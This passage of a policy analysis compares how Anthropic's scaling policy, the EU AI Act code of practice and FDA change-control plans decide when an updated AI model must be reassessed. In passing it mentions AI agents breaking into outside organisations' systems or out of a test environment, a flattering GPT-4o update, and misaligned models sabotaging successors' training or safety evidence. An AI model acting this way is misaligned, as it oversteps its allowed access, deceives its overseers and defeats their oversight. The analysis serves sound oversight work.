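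Capability is the harder part of the objection to answer, because a customer's scaffold may make the model more capable than the developer's own scaffold did. The developer could rerun its tests in the most popular outside scaffolds every few months, which would cover most ordinary use. Someone who builds a private scaffold for hacking is unlikely to submit it for testing, so the developer also has to test with the best scaffold it can build and leave a safety margin in case the private one is better.

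## Anthropic's scaling policy: from a size-of-change trigger to a calendar

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, also depends on a safety margin to cover model improvements that nobody has tested yet. The policy was the first of its kind when Anthropic published it in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have since followed. Until February 2026, Anthropic decided when to repeat a full assessment partly by measuring how much a model had improved, but it now repeats them mainly on a schedule.

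### Fourfold growth or six months

Under version 2, which took effect in October 2024, Anthropic began with a preliminary assessment. This established whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through a full assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists two conditions, either of which was enough to trigger a new full assessment:

- The model's effective compute had grown at least fourfold.
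- Six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

If a model met neither condition, Anthropic didn't have to test it further. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could still order a full assessment.

Compute is the number of calculations that go into training a model. Effective compute also takes account of better methods. If a company doubles its compute and finds a training method that is twice as efficient, effective compute rises 2 × 2 = 4 times. To measure it, the company works backwards from test results. A K-fold increase means that the new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with K times as much training compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model's score would rise by 5 points with each doubling of its compute. A new model that scores Δ points higher then has

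K = 2^(Δ ÷ 5)

times the effective compute, and a gain of 10 points reaches the fourfold limit.

This trigger was meant to catch growth in raw ability, whether it came from more hardware or better training methods. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during the first large training run, and called the best way of doing so an open research question. It had no good measure of how much fine-tuning, better prompts and better scaffolds added after that run, so the older policy already used elapsed months as a substitute.

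The policy applied the two conditions separately, so a model with 3.5 times the effective compute and five months of fine-tuning met neither, although it might have improved more than one that just met the fourfold threshold. Both conditions also concerned capability rather than alignment. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned, but a run that small would hardly affect effective compute.

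Anthropic aimed to finish a full assessment within about a month of a trigger. Its testers had to test versions without safety training and consider the scaffolds and fine-tuning a realistic attacker could use. They also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold, it had to act as though the model had reached it and strengthen the safeguards. When a model was just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step until those safeguards were ready.

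### Three months was too short

In version 1, the time limit was three months. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished its last evaluations under that version three days late. Some of those evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic extended the limit to six months because the shorter one had pushed its teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly.

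Version 1 also called for a sixfold safety buffer between a tested model and a dangerous threshold. That size makes sense with a new assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute, because a model just short of the next assessment has used up a factor of 4, leaving a factor of 1.5 for improvements that effective compute doesn't capture. But Anthropic found that it hadn't designed its evaluations in one domain to establish such a buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. Version 2 replaced the number with informal forecasts.

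### Risk Reports

Version 3 also dropped the fourfold rule. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, each report describes the situation on a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication and includes every model publicly available on that date.

The report also covers some models that only Anthropic's employees use. Anthropic includes these when it judges that they could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, because they might be misaligned in high-stakes work or could automate research. The report must cover any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research.

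Anthropic describes each model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also review any models it began using internally since the last report, and any noteworthy changes to its safeguards in that time.

A new release doesn't require a new Risk Report, but it may require a shorter analysis:

| What happens | What Anthropic has to publish | Deadline |
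|---|---|---|
| Time passes | A Risk Report | Every three to six months |
| Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed | An analysis of that model | At release |
| Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed | An analysis of that model | Within 30 days |
| Anthropic makes a smaller update to a public model | Nothing separate under this policy | The next Risk Report |

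Anthropic kept a trigger based on the size of a change, but removed the number, so the company now decides what "significantly more capable" means. This is more flexible than the earlier measure, which nobody fully trusted, but outsiders will find it harder to show that Anthropic failed to publish a required analysis.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted, meaning that readers of the public version couldn't properly judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review of any report. Reviewers see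 an almost unredacted version, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic (2026) explained that fixed capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

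Anthropic also argued that one company couldn't solve the problem alone, because the strongest safeguards might need help from governments and a company that stopped to build them could fall behind less careful ones. It therefore turned some of its commitments into recommendations for the whole industry.

Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, gives a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought the old policy distorted Anthropic's assessments of its own models. Admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold would have meant extremely expensive safeguards or a pause, so there was constant pressure to argue that it hadn't. He expects a Risk Report to be easier to write honestly because it only has to describe the risk.

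Karnofsky also noticed a useful side effect of an earlier report on Anthropic's safeguards. When colleagues discussed loosening a filter or exempting a customer, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. A periodic report can thus discourage bad changes between assessments, even if nobody tests each one. This only works for changes that employees recognise as relevant to safety, which would probably exclude a prompt edit meant to shorten answers.

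### Promises and self-reporting

Most of the criticism was about the move away from pausing. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In the discussion below Karnofsky's essay, one critic objected that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals, and that revising the policy had been hard. He had started pushing for the new version a year before it came out.

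Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first about the loss of the pause commitment, but became more positive after studying the details. An escape clause had always made the commitment conditional, and they preferred openness about its limits to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They particularly welcomed the coverage of internal models, which no other frontier company reported on in such a structured way. But they worried that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

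The second objection matters more for verification. Anthropic's main internal protection is that at least 200 employees see each final report without redactions and can raise concerns. This is better than leaving the judgement to a few executives, but these readers all work for the company. Karnofsky concedes that the threshold for compulsory outside review should ideally be lower. He set it high because this kind of review was new, and Anthropic might have been committed to a review when no suitable reviewer was available.

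In practice, Anthropic has gone beyond the minimum. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it removed nothing. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was beginning to get "employee-like access".

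A second review drew on more information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Self-reporting would hide this kind of disagreement. But METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it refers to, and Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 four days later.

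### The argument against tying checks to releases

Some AI safety researchers favour regular reports over requirements attached to each release, partly because companies are in a hurry to release models. If a company can't launch a model until a report is finished, its employees will finish the report on time, whether or not it is good. Apollo Research's hurried tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which ended without a formal assessment, are an example.

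Anthropic's experience complicates the argument, because its teams had to rush to meet a three-month calendar under version 1. A regular deadline causes less trouble if it leaves enough time and missing it by a week doesn't delay a product. The coverage date also helps, because employees don't have to add last-minute changes to a report they have nearly finished.

The stronger reason is that a check at release comes too late for internal deployment. By the time the public gets a model, employees may have been using it for months, and thieves could already have stolen its weights. Anthropic's policy also describes the danger that a misaligned model inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence used to judge their safety. A check at release does not protect against either, and it never applies if a company decides not to release its most capable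 model. Strict release requirements might even encourage a company to keep such a model to itself.

A company could instead run a full assessment before each internal deployment. That would protect against more risks, but it would make the rush worse, since researchers want to use new models as soon as possible. The company would also struggle to say when an internal deployment begins if employees keep switching to newer checkpoints.

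The compromise is to report every quarter, with an extra requirement for internal models that are much more capable than the public ones. Its weakness is that a new model may be in use for months before any report covers it, and until then the company has to treat the results for an older model as evidence about the newer one. The researchers who favour quarterly reports accept this only if progress is reasonably slow and continuous, and the safeguards would still be adequate for any model the company might plausibly train in the next six months or so.

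### How large a buffer has to be

The size of the buffer depends on how fast models improve. If capability doubles every d months and reports appear every c months, the buffer has to cover growth by a factor of

2^(c ÷ d).

For a rate of growth, Anthropic's policy has an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year. Effective compute then grows 3 × 3 = 9 times a year, which means that it doubles every

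d = 12 ÷ log₂ 9 ≈ 3.8 months.

With reports every six months and effective compute doubling every 3.8 months, the buffer has to cover 2^(6 ÷ 3.8) ≈ 3 times the effective compute of the assessed model. Anthropic uses the figure of ninefold growth a year to illustrate a definition, not as a measurement of its own progress. In the same example, doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of growth into one, so effective compute would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times a year and double every 1.9 months.

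| Age of the latest assessment when the next report appears | Growth at 9× a year | Growth at 81× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7× | 3× |
| 6 months | 3× | 9× |
| 7 months | 3.6× | 13× |

The last row is the longest gap that the policy allows, because a report can describe models as they were 30 days before publication.

Doubling the speed of progress squares the growth factor between reports. The sixfold buffer from version 1 would more than cover a six-month interval at the slower rate. At the faster rate, progress would use up the buffer in just under five months, so the company would have to report more often or build stronger safeguards in advance.

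The old fourfold trigger would have adjusted automatically to the rate of progress. At ninefold growth a year, a model takes about 7.6 months to grow fourfold, so Anthropic would have reached the six-month limit first. At 81-fold growth a year, it takes only 3.8 months, so the fourfold rule would have forced an earlier assessment. Under the fixed calendar, the maximum interval between reports remains six months even if the rate of progress doubles, though Anthropic's policy treats such a doubling as a reason for outside review of a heavily redacted report.

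The extra analyses for more capable models partly make up for this. At the faster rate, effective compute grows by a factor of only about 1.4 in 30 days. But for an internal model, the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that the model's risks are significantly greater, which may take weeks of testing.

ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. This suggests that a buffer based on last year's progress would be too small. It doesn't show that effective compute is growing 81 times a year, since the starting rate may not have been 9 times a year.

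Outsiders can't easily check the rate. METR's evaluators saw extensive internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative because it could help other developers speed up. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations, so even someone who had seen all of it would struggle to calculate d.

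The formula also assumes smooth growth, but Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. A threefold buffer would be too small if a new training method brought a fivefold improvement in a month. Effective compute is also an imprecise measure of danger. A threefold increase might hardly affect a model's knowledge of biology but make it much better at finding software flaws, so a company needs a separate buffer for each kind of risk.

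### Triggers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In METR's comparison, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's triggers depend more on what has changed than on the date, and OpenAI's also include significant changes in deployment.

The difference matters when a company rebuilds a scaffold, for example by giving an existing model a web browser and permission to work unattended for a day. OpenAI's rule fits this case best, because a change in deployment can be enough to trigger it. Under Google DeepMind's rule, someone would first have to find that the model's capabilities or performance had improved. Under Anthropic's rule, the same weights in a new scaffold might not count as a new model, but the next Risk Report would cover them.

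The main advantage of a calendar is that it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that a change was important. Six months is a common interval, which Microsoft and the European Commission's code also use. A trigger based on changes can take effect sooner, but a company has to run some tests to find out whether it has been met. The two rules work better together, since the calendar can catch small changes that add up and the trigger can catch a large change between reports.

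### A 14-day wait inside Anthropic

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic added an experimental 14-day delay between training each model that advances the frontier and using it for research to make future models more capable.

During the two-week wait, evaluators could find a serious fault before the model helps to design its successor, whereas a Risk Report would usually come too late. Anthropic already had a review process before internal deployment, but it set aside only 24 hours for Mythos Preview. Two weeks is a considerable improvement, provided that somebody uses the time to test the model.

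The restriction applies only to capabilities research. An employee could still use the model for other work during the 14 days, and a misaligned model might do damage there too.

It is also unclear how the rule would apply to a model that changes every week. If each new checkpoint counted as an advance, researchers would always be working with a version at least two weeks old. If Anthropic considered each update too small to count, the wait would never apply, even if the updates added up to a large change. Comparing each checkpoint with the last one that went through the wait would solve this.

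A 14-day wait would do little to slow AI progress. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly inadequate for that purpose. Even on his optimistic assumption that self-improving AI would need six more generations of models to reach the most dangerous level, the waits would total only 84 days.

The 14-day delay is more useful as time for testing. It gives evaluators ten business days, half the European code's minimum for a full assessment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reported that Amodei said the delay could grow over time. If Anthropic doubled it to 28 days, evaluators could finish a full assessment before the model started work on the next one.

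## EU rules for general-purpose models: reassessment before a material change

The European code of practice behind the 20-business-day figure requires companies that sign it to update the risk assessments of their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They must do so sooner if something undermines their reasons for thinking a model is safe enough. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

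The code helps companies comply with the AI Act, an EU law that entered into force in August 2024. The Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that supply these models in the EU under their own name. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

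*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes how providers can meet these duties. The signatories listed on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A provider that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, and may get more questions from the Commission, including about changes to its models.

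### One model, many versions

An update by the original developer almost never creates a new model legally. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model starts with its large pre-training run, and all later changes by its provider are part of the same model. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers compress, merge and retrain weights in so many ways that it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins. The preliminary guidelines had a compute threshold for the original provider too, but the final version dropped it. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

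Product names therefore don't determine whether two releases count as the same model. GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 could be one model or two, depending on whether OpenAI did a new pre-training run between them, and outsiders usually can't tell.

A provider's duties last for a model's whole life, so it can't escape them by calling an update minor. But the same definition of a model's life creates a gap for old models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 comply with the Act, and the guidelines apply this extra time to the whole life of such a model. Read literally, the guidelines would allow a company to keep updating an old model for two years before it had to comply. The gap matters less as developers replace those models.

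The broad definition also means that the compute of many small updates adds up. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and each weekly update adds 2 × 10²². (These figures are invented.) The model reaches 10²⁵ after

(10²⁵ − 9 × 10²⁴) ÷ (2 × 10²²) = 50 weeks.

The provider must keep count and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has reached the limit or will reach it.

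### When another company modifies the model

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, the threshold is 10²⁵.

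Developers often keep their training compute secret. If the other company doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk becomes

10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

The fallback threshold is a hundred times lower for other general-purpose models. Most models with systemic risk took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, so their fallback is usually stricter than a threshold based on the actual figure. A company like Cursor, which built Composer 2 by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, has to work out whether its training exceeds the threshold.

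Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. The guidelines themselves call it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Compute grows roughly in proportion to the amount of training text, so if a model was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, another company would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. The 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o misaligned would come to about 3 million tokens if each had 500, which is less than a millionth of that amount. Training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers can also add a lot of skill for little compute, and the count leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model.

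The threshold does have practical advantages. A company can estimate its compute before it starts, with an acceptable error of up to 30%. Small businesses that fine-tune a model for their own customers don't take on duties meant for frontier developers. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first.

The threshold also decides only who is responsible for a modification, not whether it is safe. The Commission argues that the original provider can't foresee how modifications above the threshold will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, and under the code its safeguards have to withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. This approach works best while the provider controls the weights. Once people have downloaded the weights, the provider can't take back the copies or update their safeguards.

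### What triggers a new assessment

For the original provider, the code uses more triggers than compute alone. Throughout a model's life, the provider runs light evaluations at "trigger points" that it chooses and justifies in its safety framework. It can define these points by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or the tools available to the model. The code sets no minimum frequency, so a company with weekly updates could test every checkpoint or one a month. The provider also has to monitor the model in use and take serious incidents into account. The evaluations, the monitoring or an incident may show that a full assessment is necessary.

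In a full assessment, the provider identifies the severe risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. The provider always has to consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Twenty business days is an example of adequate time for evaluation teams, including outside evaluators. A provider can allow less if it can justify the shorter time as adequate.

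The provider explains the result in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and how large the safety margin is. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The list is one of the code's most useful requirements, because the provider has to name those conditions before it has a finished update that it wants to release.

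After release, the provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give several examples:

- One of the listed conditions has come true.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or available tools have changed materially, for instance through more post-training or more inference compute.
- People use the model, or build it into products, in a materially different way.
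- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the old assessment was materially inaccurate.

A similar model can belong to a competitor, so if one company's agent breaks out of a test environment, a rival with a comparable model may have to review its own assessment, even if it has changed nothing.

When a provider's deliberate change creates the grounds for reassessment, the provider has to complete the full assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds. It has to send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally. A provider that the office considers to be acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it immediately sends an interim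 version with the main justification.

### A weekly update and a web browser

In a hypothetical example, a model completed 40% of a set of hacking tasks in its last full assessment. In its report, the provider says the risk is acceptable below 50%, and lists a score of 45% as a condition that would undermine this conclusion.

The provider then trains the model for another week on users' feedback. The new version is legally still the same model. If the provider's framework calls for a light evaluation of every update and the score is 41%, the provider can probably ship the update without telling anyone. A few months later, another update scores 46%. This meets one of the listed conditions, so the provider has to hold the update back for a full assessment. If that takes 20 business days, the update ships at least four weeks late. In the meantime, the provider can keep releasing versions that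 stay below 45%, and it may be able to reuse its biology results if the new training didn't affect them.

With 500 tasks, the margin of error is about four points, so a score of 44% gives little assurance. The code directs providers to allow for measurement error and later improvements in capability when they set their safety margins, but it lets them choose the size of those margins.

Suppose the provider gives the model a web browser without changing its weights, as OpenAI did for agents on its platform in September. Under the code, access to additional tools is one way a model can change materially. If the browser makes the model much better at finding and attacking websites, the provider needs a full assessment before release. Evaluators are supposed to test a model with the tools it is likely to have in use, including tools the provider is only considering. If they already tested it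 with a browser, the old justification probably still holds and the provider can avoid the delay.

The code doesn't work through cases like these, so the table is an interpretation of how it would apply.

| What happens | What the provider probably has to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| A weekly update leaves the results of light tests about the same | Nothing separate | At the next regular report |
| A weekly update meets a condition listed in the report | Full assessment and updated report | Before release |
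| The provider adds a powerful tool that it has never tested with the model | Full assessment and updated report | Before release |
| The provider adds a tool that the last assessment covered | Probably nothing separate | At the next regular report |
| A customer builds a scaffold that makes the model much more capable | Full assessment and updated report, if this undermines the justification | Within a reasonable time after the provider learns of it |
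| An accident adds old instructions to the system prompt | Fix the fault, then reassess if it undermines the justification | Within a reasonable time |

The rule for deliberate changes doesn't help with accidents such as the one that made Grok praise Hitler, since nobody at xAI decided to change the prompt. It also depends on the provider knowing what a deliberate change will do. OpenAI deliberately released the flattering version of GPT-4o but had no test that showed how much its behaviour had changed. The code lists harmful manipulation among the main risks and public mental health among the subjects to consider, so a provider might now look for this kind of fault. It is unclear whether a few employees' feeling that a model seems "off" would count as reasonable grounds.

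### "Similarly safe or safer"

A provider can reduce its work by showing that a version is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. For each kind of risk, it has to meet three conditions:

1. After looking for possible risks, the provider doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new version to cause harm.
2. The new version scores no higher than the reference version on relevant light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider may ignore minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
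3. The provider knows of no difference in design, capability, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk has risen.

The second condition mainly limits capability, so a weekly update that makes a model friendlier but no better at anything dangerous would easily pass the benchmarks. Under the first condition, the provider should still ask whether a friendlier model could manipulate people in new ways. Under the third, it should compare the two versions' refusals. But the third condition covers only known differences, so a provider that never measured refusals could truthfully say it knew of no change. The provider has to leave a wider margin when it lacks information, which partly addresses this problem.

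If the new version qualifies, the provider doesn't have to hire outside evaluators, give others free access for testing after release, or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the version qualifies for every risk, the provider can also skip the six-month update. The provider still has to explain to the AI Office why the comparison is valid.

The provider must also know the reference version well and have no good reason to doubt its safety. The reference version must have completed a full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received its report. However, a model that reached the market before the code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment. This exception is becoming less useful to frontier developers, because a new model that is much better than the old one at hacking or biology fails the second condition.

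### Whether small differences can add up

If Cursor compared each version of Composer only with the one before it, drift could occur in the training loop. The requirement for a fully assessed reference seems to solve this problem, but only if a version that passed by comparison can't become the reference for the next one.

The code doesn't explicitly state whether a "similarly safe" version can itself become a reference. One plausible reading is that it can, because it has gone through the assessment process with only the permitted omissions and the AI Office has its report. A stricter reading, also plausible, is that those omissions rule it out because the assessment was not a full one.

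The wording favours the stricter reading. If a reference loses its status, the provider has six months to find another reference or to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment for the version that relied on it. That phrase implies the earlier assessment was incomplete. Under its own terms, the code should also be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce severe risks.

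Either reading would stop a chain of weekly updates, because a version released after only light tests has no full assessment of its own. The looser reading matters more for numbered releases. If each release could score one point above its reference without the difference counting as material, a company with four releases a year could let the score rise four points annually without ever bringing in an outside evaluator.

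A fully assessed reference doesn't stop drift from one full assessment to the next, because each assessment starts a new comparison and the model may by then be much more capable. The limit at that point is the level of risk that the provider's own framework defines as acceptable. Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which may let a company accept more risk when competitors release potentially unsafe systems. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. If every company used them freely, the acceptable level of risk could rise as the models become more capable.

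### Who decides what is material

The provider is the first to decide whether a change is material. The code's glossary defines "appropriate" and "state of the art" but not "material", so two companies could treat the same five-point rise in a hacking score differently. Some flexibility is sensible, because five points may mean little in one test and a lot in another. But the provider also has a reason to decide that a change is not material, because it would otherwise face a delay.

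The code limits this conflict of interest by dividing responsibility inside the company. Executives in charge of research or products manage the risks from their own work. A different executive, who must not run research or product development, supports and monitors them. The board or another independent body oversees both, and an audit function checks whether the arrangement is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses these roles and gives providers a detailed checklist. If a model is updated weekly and the independent executive sees only a summary months later instead of each decision, an engineer who classifies a change as minor may settle the matter alone.

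The AI Office can disagree with the provider. It receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and can ask for records of the evaluations and key decisions. It is well placed to notice that a provider ignored one of its own listed conditions, but less likely to notice an update that the provider never tested.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, supported by members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The groups argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. They are right that if a company judges for itself when to reassess a model, someone needs to be able to check that judgement. For frequent updates, an inspector would need the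 report and also the test results for the versions that the company decided not to reassess.

### The six-month report

A developer can reasonably object that a fixed deadline wastes expert time when a model has hardly changed. It can also encourage shallow work, as Anthropic found when it had to repeat its evaluations every three months. The exceptions answer part of this objection. A provider can skip the six-month update in any of these cases:

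- The model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed since the last report.
- The provider will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model is similarly safe or safer for every risk that the provider has identified.

A model with weekly updates will rarely meet the first exception, because it requires no change at all, while the test elsewhere in the code is whether something has changed "materially". The provider would normally have to rely on the comparison with a reference, which means measuring the combined effect of six months of updates. That seems fair, since the provider can then skip the report.

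The exception for an upcoming model spares the provider a detailed update on a model that will soon stop being its top model. The new model needs an assessment before release anyway. But the provider may cancel the new model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned release. The code doesn't specify what happens to the skipped report in that case. The obvious solution would be to make the report due as soon as the provider cancels or postpones the release.

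The six-month rule covers only a provider's most capable models on the market. A cheaper model with hundreds of millions of users can go longer without a scheduled update, though the other triggers still apply. The rule should add only a modest burden for Anthropic, whose own policy already requires a Risk Report every three to six months.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the start of enforcement, along with a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on these models. The whistleblower channel could help with verifying updates, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that the company skipped a test.

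The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards and order a recall. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with turnover above €500 million, which include the largest developers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

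The most serious requests concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into outside organisations' systems over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office found that the documents the two companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. In November, Uuk reports, the Commission asked for more details, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. That request comes close to asking whether they followed the code's rule on reassessment after an incident.

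Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One possible obstacle is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a model's lifecycle begins at pre-training, and providers are expected to manage its risks from then on. The answer matters for any rule on updates because companies often use a new checkpoint internally before customers get it.

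The Commission does not seem to have gone beyond requests and warnings so far. The November open letter urged it to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The Commission is also preparing for slow cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. A model updated weekly could go through about 520 versions in that time, so investigators will depend on the provider's records to find out what a particular version could do.

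The public can't tell whether providers have been updating their Model Reports. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI described how its safety work fits the code just before enforcement began, but a general description doesn't show what a company did after a particular update. The full reports go to the AI Office. Providers have to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce severe risks, and they can remove sensitive details. Each updated report must list what changed, with a version number and a date. Publishing just those lists would let outsiders see how often each company reassesses its models, with little risk to trade secrets.

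The code appears unchanged since July 2025, based on the text on the Commission's website in September 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the code at least every two years, so the first review should come by July 2027. Signatories would then have to agree to any new text, and they can withdraw at any time, so some might leave if the code became much stricter. The AI Office can also issue guidance on the code's concepts without changing the text. It could use this guidance to give examples of material changes and explain how to count a long series of small ones.

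## Medical devices and EU high-risk systems: changes approved in advance

The European code lets each provider judge whether an update is material. A medical device manufacturer can instead describe future changes in a document that the regulator approves together with the product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this document a predetermined change control plan.

Normally, a manufacturer needs a new authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that learns from data, that could mean a new application for every retraining. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the main US law on food, drugs and medical devices. A manufacturer can now skip the new application if the change is consistent with a plan that FDA has authorised.

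FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan for an AI device should contain. FDA issued the current version in August 2025, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). Unlike section 515C, the guidance isn't binding.

### The three parts of a plan

1. In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will carry out the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
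2. In the modification protocol, it explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance.
3. In the impact assessment, it weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and the cumulative effect of all of them. OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update shows why the last two matter.

FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the latest previous version, which would also limit drift in a loop like Cursor's. If a version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer should record the failure and keep the change out of the product. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This prevents a company from repeating a test until a bad version passes by chance.

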